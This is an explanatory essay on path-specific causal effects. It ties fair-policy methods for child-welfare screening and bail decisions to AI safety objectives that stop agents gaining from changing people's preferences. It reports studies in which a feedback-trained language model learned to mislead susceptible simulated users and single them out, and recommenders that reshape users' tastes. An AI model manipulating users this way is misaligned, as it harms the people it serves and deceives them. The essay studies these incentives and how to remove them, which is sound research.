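# How well fair-treatment policy constraints model an AI agent barred from manipulating humans

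## What does it mean to rule out an effect along one causal path?

A cause can affect an outcome along more than one path. A drug can act on a disease directly and also affect it by changing what else the patient takes. A person's race can affect an official's decision about them through the official's prejudice, and also through circumstances that the official has good reason to consider. A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect on an outcome that travels along chosen causal paths, while the other paths stay at their reference values. Statisticians have methods for finding the best decision rule that keeps one such effect at zero. AI safety researchers use the same mathematics to train agents that gain nothing from changing people.

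Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, use a child-abuse hotline as their motivating example. The hotline receives thousands of calls a year, and for each one a screener with a calculated risk score must decide whether to send a caseworker to the family. Race must not affect that decision directly, so the agency should not be more likely to visit one of two otherwise identical families because of its race. But if race is associated with some behaviour that predicts abuse, Nabi and colleagues suggest that it may be acceptable for a screener to act on that behaviour. The rule therefore has to block the direct path from race to the decision while leaving the path through behaviour open. The US Administration for Children and Families (ACF) is paying ten jurisdictions about $600,000 each to pilot predictive tools, and some of them will use the tools to triage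 hotline calls, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*.

In the AI safety case, a developer trains an assistant on users' ratings. The assistant can raise its ratings by giving people what they want, or by shifting what they want towards something easier to supply. The developer would like to rule out the second method. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, raise the same worry about recommender systems, which can score well by making users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to their existing tastes. Writing a better reward is hard because someone would have to specify which preferences people ought to have.

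### Why deleting the variable is not enough

Removing race from the screening rule's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, fails because other inputs carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a résumé and a person's browsing history as examples, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) adds location. New York City's child-welfare agency runs a tool with this problem, which scores families on 279 variables to pick out cases for extra review. Race is not among the 279, but borough, zoning area and community district are, and The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) quotes a report that describes such variables as possible "partial proxies for race". Deleting every variable that correlates with race would block the path through geography,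 but it would also remove facts about a family that a screener ought to weigh.

Leaving preferences out of the assistant's reward fails for a similar reason. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the reward still depends on preferences if they affect something it does count, such as clicks or ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user was unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation made users who went ahead enjoy it, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. In another setting, where a booking tool had failed, the model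 sometimes tried to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea. No term in the reward referred to what the user wanted, but the model's messages still affected the rating by changing the user's decision.

Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking setup is unrealistic. But in a therapy setting where only 2% of the simulated users were open to this kind of manipulation, the model learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. Ratings from real people provide weaker evidence of the same problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion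 received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. People may simply like to defer, as Sharma and colleagues allow, and the correlation does not prove that training on ratings produces manipulation, but it suggests that a developer who rewards approval will sometimes reward influence over users.

### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

To rule out an effect along one causal path while allowing it along another, we need a causal graph. This is a diagram in which each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly causes the second. The arrows never form a loop. In the hotline graph, arrows run from race S to the decision A and to facts about the family M, and from M to A. In the assistant's graph, arrows run from the action A (such as a message) to the reward Y and to the user's preferences Z, and from Z to Y. A variable on a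 path between cause and effect, like M or Z, is called a mediator. X stands for everything else recorded before the decision.

A policy is a rule that uses the available information to choose an action, such as making a visit in response to a call or sending a particular message. The outcome Y is the number the policy should make large. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, Y is usually called the reward.

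An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside and lets everything downstream respond. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, describe it as removing every arrow into the variable and putting a constant in its place. The result can differ greatly from what we see in cases where the variable happened to have that value. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, illustrate this with invented hiring data. Half the applicants are men, the employer favours men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a criminal conviction. The employer hires 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, so a conviction seems to do no harm. If convictions were assigned at random, regardless of sex, the same employer would hire 3.5% of people with a conviction and 12.5% of those without. The raw figures don't show this penalty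 because nearly everyone with a conviction was a man, and the employer favours men.

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken under an intervention that may never have happened. Y(a) is the outcome had the action been a. For a patient who took a pill, we can observe Y(1) but never Y(0), the outcome had the patient not taken it.

### Blocking a route without freezing the mediator

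One way to block a causal path is to fix the mediator at some value. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001 and contains the general definition of a path-specific effect, explains why this often answers the wrong question. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. A researcher could give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those on the drug with those off it. Or the researcher could ask what the drug would do if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. For this patient, the drug has a direct effect if the aspirin dose is fixed anywhere above zero, but no direct effect if the patient takes the amount they would have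 taken without the drug, which is none.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches. The second calculation is the relevant one, because people would still take aspirin for headaches with other causes. The assistant's developer is in a similar position. Users' preferences will drift with or without the assistant, and the developer wants to exclude only the drift that the assistant causes.

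Pearl writes the second calculation as one counterfactual nested inside another. If Z is the mediator, the expression is Y(a, Z(a′)), the outcome under action a with Z as it would have been under the reference action a′. To evaluate it, we find the value Z would take under a′, then suppose a was taken instead, set Z to that value, and read off Y. No patient can go through both scenarios, so the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such terms "cross-world". Sometimes, though, a physical intervention can produce the same combination. Nabi and Shpitser point out that smoking delivers both smoke and nicotine. If only the smoke causes lung cancer, a nicotine patch gives someone a smoker's nicotine exposure with a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer.

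American courts have reasoned this way without the notation. In a 1996 employment case, a federal appeals court said the central question was whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Pearl treats this as a nested counterfactual, in which the race the employer reacts to changes but the employee's qualifications stay as they were under the original race.

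### A pill with two routes

Let A be 1 if a patient takes a pill and 0 if not. The pill improves sleep, so let Z, the patient's sleep quality, be 1 with the pill and 0 without it. The patient's health score is Y = 2A + 3Z. The values of A and Z can be combined in four ways. Two of these are cross-world, meaning they pair one choice about the pill with the sleep quality that would result from the other choice.

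| Pill | Sleep (Z) as it would be | Counterfactual | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not taken | without the pill | Y(0, Z(0)) | 0 |
| Taken | with the pill | Y(1, Z(1)) | 5 |
| Taken | without the pill | Y(1, Z(0)) | 2 |
| Not taken | with the pill | Y(0, Z(1)) | 3 |

The total effect of the pill is 5. The direct effect, Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0)), is 2, and the other 3 runs through Z.

Suppose a rival pill raises the score by 4 directly and does not affect sleep. A doctor who wants the highest score prescribes the first pill, 5 against 4, but one who may not count benefits that arrive through sleep prescribes the rival, 4 against 2. Leaving out the 3 points gained through sleep changes which pill the doctor picks, but it doesn't change the first pill's effects, and anyone who takes that pill still ends up with Z = 1.

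The two parts add up to 5 because the equation is linear, as Pearl shows. If we add the term 4AZ, so that the pill works better in people who sleep well, the total effect becomes 9. The direct effect is still 2, and better sleep without the pill still adds 3. The other 4 appears only when the pill and better sleep occur together, and someone has to decide which path to assign it to. Scoring the pill by Y(1, Z(0)) leaves out this 4 as well as the 3.

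In larger graphs, the same method can be applied to each arrow separately. Pearl's definition begins with a chosen set of arrows. Each variable receives the values that follow from the new action a along the chosen arrows, and the values it would have received under a′ along all other arrows. The path-specific effect is the total change in Y when the action changes from a′ to a in this modified model.

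In the hotline case, the cause is race and the result is the decision, so Nabi and colleagues write the direct effect as the average of A(s, M(s′)) minus the average of A(s′). This difference is how much more often the agency would visit if it reacted to race s while the facts about each family stayed as they would be under race s′. Farquhar and colleagues score an agent's action a by Y(a, Z(a′)), where a′ is some default action.

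### The formula for one mediator

With a single mediator, the distribution of the nested counterfactual comes from three ordinary probabilities:

p(Y(a, Z(a′))) = Σ_x Σ_z p(Y | a, z, x) p(z | a′, x) p(x)

In the formula, p(x) is the share of people with background x, and p(z | a′, x) is the chance that Z takes the value z for a person with that background under the reference action a′. The term p(Y | a, z, x) is the distribution of outcomes for that person under the action a, once Z has that value. The formula multiplies these three terms and sums the products over every background and every value of Z. If the middle term had a instead of a′, the sum would give the action's effect along all causal paths.

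The middle term matters little in the pill example because Z without the pill is always 0. Suppose instead that 10% of patients sleep well without the pill and 80% with it, and go back to Y = 2A + 3Z. The average of Y(1, Z(0)) keeps the 10% of good sleepers from the reference world without the pill, so it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. The average score without the pill is 0.3, so the direct effect is again 2. With the pill and all routes open, the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4, so the total effect is 4.1 and the part through sleep is 2.1.

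All this holds only if X includes the common causes of A, Z and Y and a further assumption links the two worlds. For some choices of path, even these conditions are not enough. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) covers such a case, in which one variable would have to behave as it does under a and as it does under a′ at the same time.

The hotline and the assistant call for the same kind of nested counterfactual, but the causes differ. In the hotline case, the cause is a family's race, which the policy cannot change, and the policy-maker wants to eliminate its forbidden effect. In the assistant's case, the cause is an action the assistant chooses, and the designer withholds credit for part of that action's effect. Does a method built for the hotline tell us how an agent like the assistant will behave?

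## How is a decision policy made to treat people fairly?

A screening rule can treat families unfairly by basing decisions on race itself or by learning from records that already contain discrimination. If officials used to remove children more readily from families of one race, an algorithm trained on those removals may treat that race as a sign of danger. Nabi and colleagues designed their method to address both problems.

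### Choosing the forbidden paths

In the hotline graph, the facts M about a family might include a record of drug use. The outcome Y combines whether child protective services later separate the child from the family and whether abuse or neglect later puts the child in hospital. Nabi and colleagues forbid race to affect the decision directly (S → A). They also forbid it to affect the outcome, either directly (S → Y) or through the decision (S → A → Y). They allow effects that pass through M.

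No statistical test can determine which paths to forbid, and Nabi and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists and the public. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a physical fitness test on which men and women score differently. A construction firm can reasonably use the results in hiring, but an accounting firm can't, so the same path from sex to hiring can be fair or discriminatory depending on the job.

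The forbidden effect on the decision is the direct effect from the earlier section, E[A(s, M(s′))] − E[A(s′)], where E is the average over families. The forbidden effect on the outcome follows the same pattern:

E[Y(s, A(s, M(s′)), M(s′))] − E[Y(s′)]

Here the agency and everyone else who affects the outcome react to the family as if its race were s, while the facts in M stay as they would be under race s′. Both effects are averages, so either can be zero even if race helps some families and hurts others.

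### The fair world

If the effects in the real data are not zero, Nabi and colleagues look for a "fair world". This is a probability distribution p* over all the variables that meets the constraints and otherwise stays as close as possible to the real distribution p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every combination v of values that the variables can take. The divergence is zero when p and q agree, and it grows when q gives a low probability to something common under p. If half of the families in the data have a drug record, a model in which 60% have one has a divergence of 0.02 from the data, and a model in which 90% have one has a divergence of 0.51. In practice, the method picks the model that makes the recorded cases most probable, among those that keep both effects within chosen limits.

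Nabi and colleagues adjust only two parts of the model: p(S | X), the distribution of race given background, and p(M | S, X), the distribution of the permitted facts given race and background. They can do this because those two parts are enough to estimate both effects. For the outcome, they average this quantity over the recorded cases:

{ 1[S = s] / p(S | X) × p(M | s′, X) / p(M | s, X) − 1[S = s′] / p(S | X) } × Y

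The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The first term picks out families of race s and gives more weight to those whose facts would be more common under race s′. The second term picks out families of race s′, so the average compares the two groups as if they had the same facts. Dividing by p(S | X) corrects for backgrounds in which one race is rare. Replacing Y with A gives the effect on the decision.

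This leaves the models of the decision and the outcome unchanged. The agency doesn't control how a visit affects a child, so it could not bring about a fair world with a different outcome mechanism. Because the decision model is unconstrained, the optimiser can search every possible rule.

### What the theorem guarantees

By Theorem 2 of the paper, both forbidden effects are zero in the distribution that combines the adjusted models of S and M with unrestricted models of the decision and the outcome. Nabi and colleagues take this to hold for any policy the agency later chooses, in which case nobody would have to check each new rule for fairness.

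That reading is too strong. If a rule sends a caseworker to every family of race s and to no others, the direct effect of race on its decisions is 1, however S and M are distributed. The proof gets zero at its last step "by choice of" the adjusted models, but Nabi and colleagues choose those models to cancel the effects in the existing data. A new rule produces different decisions and outcomes, so the effects may no longer cancel.

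In practice, a further step rules out the discriminatory policy by hiding each family's actual race and actual M from the rule. With a single decision to make, a rule that sees neither can't react to race directly. Race's effect on the outcome is less certain to stay at zero, because if race still affects what happens to a child after the visit, an effect that averaged out to zero under the old decisions may not under the new ones.

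### New cases come from the unfair world

Nabi and colleagues hide S and M for a different reason. They fit the policy to the fair world, but the next caller lives in the real one, where the facts in M follow the unadjusted distribution. A policy that used those facts as recorded would lose the connection to the fair world. So for each possible action, the method averages the expected outcome over the values of S and M that families with the same background X would have in the fair world:

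Q*(X, a) = Σ Q(X, s, m, a) p*(s, m | X)

Q is the expected outcome of action a for a family with a given background, race and set of facts. The sum runs over every s and m. The method can instead replace the family's real S and M with random draws from p*.

This can waste a lot of information. Suppose a visit is worth 8 to a child whose parents have a drug record and −2 to a child whose parents don't, and that 30% of families with a certain background have such a record in the fair world. The average value of a visit is 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 = 1, so the agency visits every family with that background, including the 70% for whom a visit does harm. Yet M contains the facts a screener was supposed to be free to act on. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge the loss and say that adjusting more parts of the model brings the fair world closer to the real one but makes the policy ignore more of what the agency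 knows about each family. Nabi and Shpitser think some loss is unavoidable, because making the best use of all the information is what produces the discrimination.

### What the constraint costs

Nabi and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 synthetic cases, each with two successive decisions, and repeated the analysis on 100 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the data). They made the sensitive attribute a useful predictor of the outcome. Its forbidden effect on the outcome was 1.918, which they constrained to within 0.1 of zero. They searched for the best policy using Q-learning and value search. Q-learning predicts the outcome of each action and works backwards from the last decision, choosing the action with the highest prediction. Value search estimates the average outcome of each rule in a fixed family and keeps the best. They also ran a simpler version with one decision.

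| Decisions | Method | Existing policy | Best policy | Best fair policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Q-learning | 4.82 | 7.219 | 6.104 |
| Two | Value search | 4.82 | 7.622 | 6.272 |
| One | Q-learning | 0.24 | 1.414 | 1.189 |
| One | Value search | 0.24 | 1.134 | 1.056 |

The fair policies kept 81% and 91% of the improvement over the existing policy when there was one decision, but only a little over half when there were two. Every fair policy still did much better than the existing one.

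The second test used COMPAS, a commercial risk score that officials across the US have used to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The data covered 5,278 Black and white defendants. Nabi and colleagues treated a score of 7 or more out of 10 as a decision to jail. They allowed race to have an effect through prior convictions but not directly. The records contain no measure of a good outcome, so Nabi and colleagues invented one: 1 for releasing someone who does not reoffend, −1 for jailing anyone, and −θ for releasing someone who does reoffend. For most values of θ, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in incarceration compared with the unconstrained policy but did not close it. They note that also blocking the path through prior convictions would narrow the gap further.

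The number of people jailed depended heavily on θ. With θ between 2 and 3, both policies would jail fewer people than were jailed in the data, and above 3 both would jail more. This kind of fairness constraint limits how race can affect the decision, but whoever writes the utility function still decides how harsh the policy is overall.

Nabi and Shpitser had earlier used COMPAS data to predict reoffending and found a smaller loss. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4% when they constrained the direct effect of race, and to 64.0% when they deleted race from the inputs. They also approximated the company's own model, which does not use race. In that approximation, being Black instead of white still multiplied the odds of a high-risk prediction by 2.1 along the direct path. This is a rough estimate because they had neither the real model nor all of its inputs.

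### Correcting the person's record instead

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object to averaging because it discards information particular to the individual. They correct the person's data and leave the model of the world unchanged. Suppose being a woman lowers a test score by 5 points for a reason the employer considers unfair. The correction raises one woman's score from 70 to 75 and another's from 90 to 95. Averaging would give both women the same score if their backgrounds matched, whereas the correction keeps the 20-point difference between them.

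For more complicated relationships, Chiappa and Gillam train a neural network to infer a hidden variable for each person, representing everything about the measurement that sex does not explain. They then recompute the measurement with sex set to a baseline value along the unfair path. On a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, they removed the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Their method was right around 80% of the time, compared with about 82% for an unconstrained model and 72% for Nabi and Shpitser's approach.

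If the model's assumed equations are wrong, however, the hidden variable contains information about sex, and the corrected record is still unfair. To counter this, Chiappa and Gillam add a training penalty that pushes the hidden variable to be similar for men and women. When they trained with the penalty for too long, accuracy fell to 74%, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies data correction to decisions made over many steps. It builds on an earlier proof that any policy is fair if it replaces the person's actual state with a list of the states they would have been in under each value of the sensitive attribute, because that list is the same whichever value the person has. But the method requires knowing or estimating those counterfactual states, and it blocks the attribute's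 whole effect instead of only its effect along chosen paths.

### Measuring unfair effects in hospitals, hiring and lending

Several recent studies use path-specific effects to audit existing decisions by people or machines, without computing a new policy. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied how much race affects the use of mechanical ventilation through blood oxygen readings from fingertip sensors, as opposed to through other measurements taken in intensive care. These sensors tend to read too high for people with dark skin, which can hide a dangerous shortage of oxygen.

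The analysis covered 37,222 admissions from hospitals across the US and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston. Along this path, race changed the share of patients put on a ventilator by less than half a percentage point in both datasets. It had a larger effect on how long patients stayed on one, adding 2.3 hours for Black patients in the national data and 7.4 hours in Boston. Leaving out the other measurements could exaggerate the effect or reverse its sign. The path includes patients' true oxygen levels as well as the sensor's error, so not all of the extra hours can be attributed to a faulty device.

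For *PopResume*, a study of hiring, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,800 résumés from US population statistics and had eight AI models score them. They separated the effect of race or sex through education and experience, which US employment law may permit, from the effect through names and addresses, which it generally does not. The two paths can interact, like the pill and better sleep in the earlier example, so they calculated each effect in both orders and took the average. They found five patterns of discrimination that comparing group averages misses.

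*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) analyzes mortgages in New York State in 2022, where lenders' denial rates differed by 7.9 percentage points between racial groups. About 1.9 points came from a direct effect of race, and 6.1 from financial factors such as debt, credit score and income. Forbidding only the direct effect would leave most of the gap in place.

### Can a fair policy be worse for everyone?

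*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) argues that constraints like these usually lead to policies that nobody should want. In one example, a college chooses among 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects both applicants' preparation and their admissions test scores. The college wants more graduates and more diversity, and it forbids race to influence admission through opportunity and test scores. The best policy that meets this constraint is a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance.

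The proof starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance of the people she might have been if her race had been different along the forbidden path. No one's chance is higher than hers, so the average can equal hers only if all of those people have the same chance she does. If she might have had any test score had her race been different, this covers everyone in the other group, and the same argument then extends to everyone in her own group.

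The lottery result does not apply to Nabi and Shpitser's version, which compares averages over broader groups instead of over people with identical records. But Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a more general theorem. For almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would produce both more graduates and more diversity. The efficient policies set a cut-off for each racial group, and cut-offs that satisfy the fairness condition for one kind of applicant will almost never satisfy it for another. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect that policies satisfying Nabi and Shpitser's version will typically be dominated too. However, their proof does not directly cover the hotline constraint, because the theorem assumes that the condition applies separately to at least two kinds of applicant, and the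 hotline constraint is a single average over all families.

How much the result matters depends on whether fairness is only a means to good outcomes. An efficient hotline policy would generally apply different risk thresholds to families of different races, which is the kind of direct effect the constraint exists to prevent. Someone who thinks a public agency should never do this has a reason to accept fewer good outcomes, unlike someone who cares only about what happens to the children.

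Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, agree that fairness almost always reduces accuracy, but they calculate the loss separately for each causal path so that a decision-maker can see which paths are worth blocking. In their simplest example, half the population has the sensitive attribute, and its direct effect on the outcome is α. Removing that effect from the predictions shrinks the gap between groups by α and adds α²/2 to the average squared error. Removing an effect half as large adds a quarter as much error, so small direct effects can be removed with little loss of accuracy. US employment law allows a similar trade-off by letting an employer defend a practice as a business necessity.

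Two further objections concern the causal model. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that it is unclear what it would mean to change a person's race while keeping them the same person. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing only what the decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application. The model may also leave out the later effects of a decision. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, simulated a bank whose refusals make applicants less able to repay future loans. An algorithm that ignored this feedback learned unfair policies even though it was constrained to lend at equal rates across groups. They show that their own algorithms, which account for the feedback, can also handle path-specific constraints.

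Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest dropping the constraint and including the value of diversity in the utility function, so that the optimiser can weigh it against everything else. A college can do this if it can say roughly how much it values diversity. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) also focuses on the utility function, because policies that satisfy causal constraints can still seem unfair.

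## How is an agent trained to gain nothing from influencing people?

An assistant can gain by changing what its users want, whereas the hotline agency cannot change a family's race. To prevent this, a designer first needs to know which parts of the world the agent would gain from changing.

### Finding an incentive in a graph

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, answer this question with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that marks which variables are the agent's decisions and which are the utilities whose sum it tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. Analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do once training has made it good at getting reward. In their main example, a recommender chooses posts (A), the posts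 affect a user's opinions (Z), and posts and opinions together determine whether the user clicks (Y).

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a way to get more reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, explain the idea by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through Z, and the other affects it in every other way. If the copy that works through Z makes a difference to the reward, the agent has an incentive to control Z. Written as a nested counterfactual, the condition is that for some action a,

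E[Y(a\*, Z(a))] ≠ E[Y(a\*, Z(a\*))]

where a\* is the agent's best action. The right-hand side is the reward the agent expects from that action. The left-hand side is what it would expect if it still took a\* but Z turned out as it would have under a. If several actions tie for best, the condition must hold for all of them. The pill that improves sleep meets it, because 3 of its 5 points come through sleep, so a doctor who maximises the score has an incentive to control sleep.

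An incentive can be ruled out from the graph alone, without numbers like these. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive over Z exactly when a chain of arrows leads from A to Z and on to Y. If no chain leads from A to Z, then Z is the same whatever the agent does. If none leads from Z to Y, the value of Z doesn't affect the reward. In either case, the two sides of the condition are equal. Conversely, for any graph with such a chain, they show how to choose equations that produce the incentive. Someone deciding whether to water a lawn may wish for rain, but has no instrumental control incentive over the weather, because the sprinkler doesn't affect it.

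A chain through Z in the graph shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. The definition also ignores side effects. If Z doesn't affect the reward, the agent has no incentive over it, even if every optimal policy changes Z in the same way.

The test also becomes unreliable when other parts of the system are learning. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, a common design in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's reward is the critic's score, and no arrow runs from what happens after the action to that score. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so the actor ends up behaving as if it wanted to control the world.

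An incentive is a property of the best policy, which a real system may not have found. Some evidence suggests that current language models do respond to incentives. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes tests of frontier models on six tasks. In the bargaining and committee tasks, where the incentive was part of how the task worked, changing it changed how much the models manipulated. Stating an incentive in the prompt was not enough to have this effect.

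Everitt and colleagues use the graph test to redesign the recommender. The designer trains a separate model of the user's preferences and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. Any change the posts make to the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. The recommender still looks for posts the user will like, because those raise predicted clicks. The predictions have to be about the user as they were before any posts changed their opinions, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

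### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this approach. They separate the parts of the world for which a designer can write a sensible reward from the parts an agent should have no incentive to control. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. People's preferences are their main example.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. Ranking the values Z can take may be impossible or unethical, as with people's political views, or designers may be unable to describe a ranking precisely. If Z is the code that calculates the agent's reward, a penalty for rewriting the code may be useless, because the agent can delete the penalty when it rewrites the code. The law may forbid the reward. A trader could easily specify a preferred price for an asset, for example, but deliberately moving the price may be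 market manipulation. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Another of their examples is software that makes users type out a full command before deleting a project, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Their method is meant for cases where accidents are unlikely to do harm but deliberate action easily could.

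They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. They know of no way to prove that something is stable, though one harmful example can prove that it isn't. If a deliberate action can harm Z, an agent could also take that action for an unrelated reason, so stability is always a matter of degree.

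### Scoring an action as if people had not changed

In the general version of the problem, an agent makes a series of decisions. Each action A can affect both the delicate state Z and everything else, X, and at the next step X and Z can affect each other. To remove the incentive to influence Z, Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows from A to Z and from X to later values of Z. If they cut only the first, the agent could still gain by influencing Z through X. An assistant might, for example, steer a user towards new friends who then change what the user wants. The arrows that lead out of Z remain, so the agent can still take people's preferences into account.

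The path-specific objective is how much the agent's action changes its total reward along the remaining arrows, compared with a default action a′. Calculating it for one decision assumes that the agent will make its later decisions using the policy it currently expects to follow.

In Proposition 1, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the cut graph allows no instrumental control incentive over Z at any later step. This follows from the graph test, since no arrows now lead from the action to Z. They also show that the objective is equal to

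Y(a, Z(a′)) − Y(a′, Z(a′))

where Y is the total reward. The term after the minus sign is the reward from the default action. It is the same for every a, so it can't affect which action scores best, and the designer can drop it. That leaves Y(a, Z(a′)), the reward the agent would get from action a if Z evolved as it would have under a′.

The agent still acts in the real world, where all the arrows remain and its actions can change people. The proposition is about what the agent gains. Training makes it optimal for the cut graph, where it gains nothing by changing Z. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agent does not intend to affect Z. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports the interpretation with a proof that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its reward.

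The designer must choose a′ and estimate how Z would have evolved. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, extrapolating how Z normally changes, or freezing Z at its current value. The estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive would return. They compute the score in simulation because experiments alone cannot measure these effects over more than one step.

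### The person on the path

The first experiment is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so much time that the agent gets a reward of only 1. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward but opens the short path. The delicate state is the person's position.

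An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a total of 10. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the path-specific agent's score as if the person will stay where they are now. While the person is on the path, pushing them appears to achieve nothing and the short path appears to be worth 0, so the agent takes the long one. If the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short path.

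To see how the agent adapts, Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short path. They also calculated a corrected score that subtracts 11 for a push, although the method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Corrected score |
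|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random slips | Takes the short path only after a slip | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that the agent with random slips pushed the person in about one run in twenty.

Farquhar and colleagues think that this flexibility is often what a designer wants, since the person is in the river anyway. But here the agent caused the accident, and the objective gives it no reason to avoid the next one. The objective doesn't count effects that pass through Z, whether good or bad. Adding a penalty for the person being in the river would not change the agent's choice, because the agent would still act as if the person were going to stay on the path. The designer would have to penalize the push itself.

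### A recommender with less to gain

The second experiment uses a simulated recommendation service designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the recommender, a small neural network, makes 10 recommendations and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click visit more often, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Many recommenders train in parallel, and every 10 steps the best ones are copied over the worst. By default, this process produces recommenders that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

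Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they consider it fine to earn loyalty through good service. In the path-specific versions, they choose which recommenders to copy by how well each would have done if users had different preferences. One version uses the users' original preferences. Another simulates what their preferences would have become with random recommendations, and a third assumes that each user comes to like their favourite topic slightly more at each step.

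Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts. The version that simulated random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, and training time rose by less than 15%. As Farquhar and colleagues intended, loyalty changed about as much as under ordinary training.

However, preferences kept drifting. Even random recommendations changed them, because users in the simulation come to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes faster drift because it shows people the same topics more often. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving recommenders to new environments at every step, so that they benefit less from the changes they cause. This slowed learning and reduced drift at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences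 drifted more. Farquhar and colleagues had compared the results of the ice-cream game with an ideal outcome, but they could not do that here because they don't know how a recommender ought to affect people's preferences.

### Influence without an incentive

Suppose that a recommender can show a user one of three articles:

| Article | Clicks now | Later clicks from changed views | Effect on the user's views |
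|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 4 | 0 | None |
| Angry commentary | 5 | 0 | Large |
| Start of a conspiracy series | 3 | 4 | Large |

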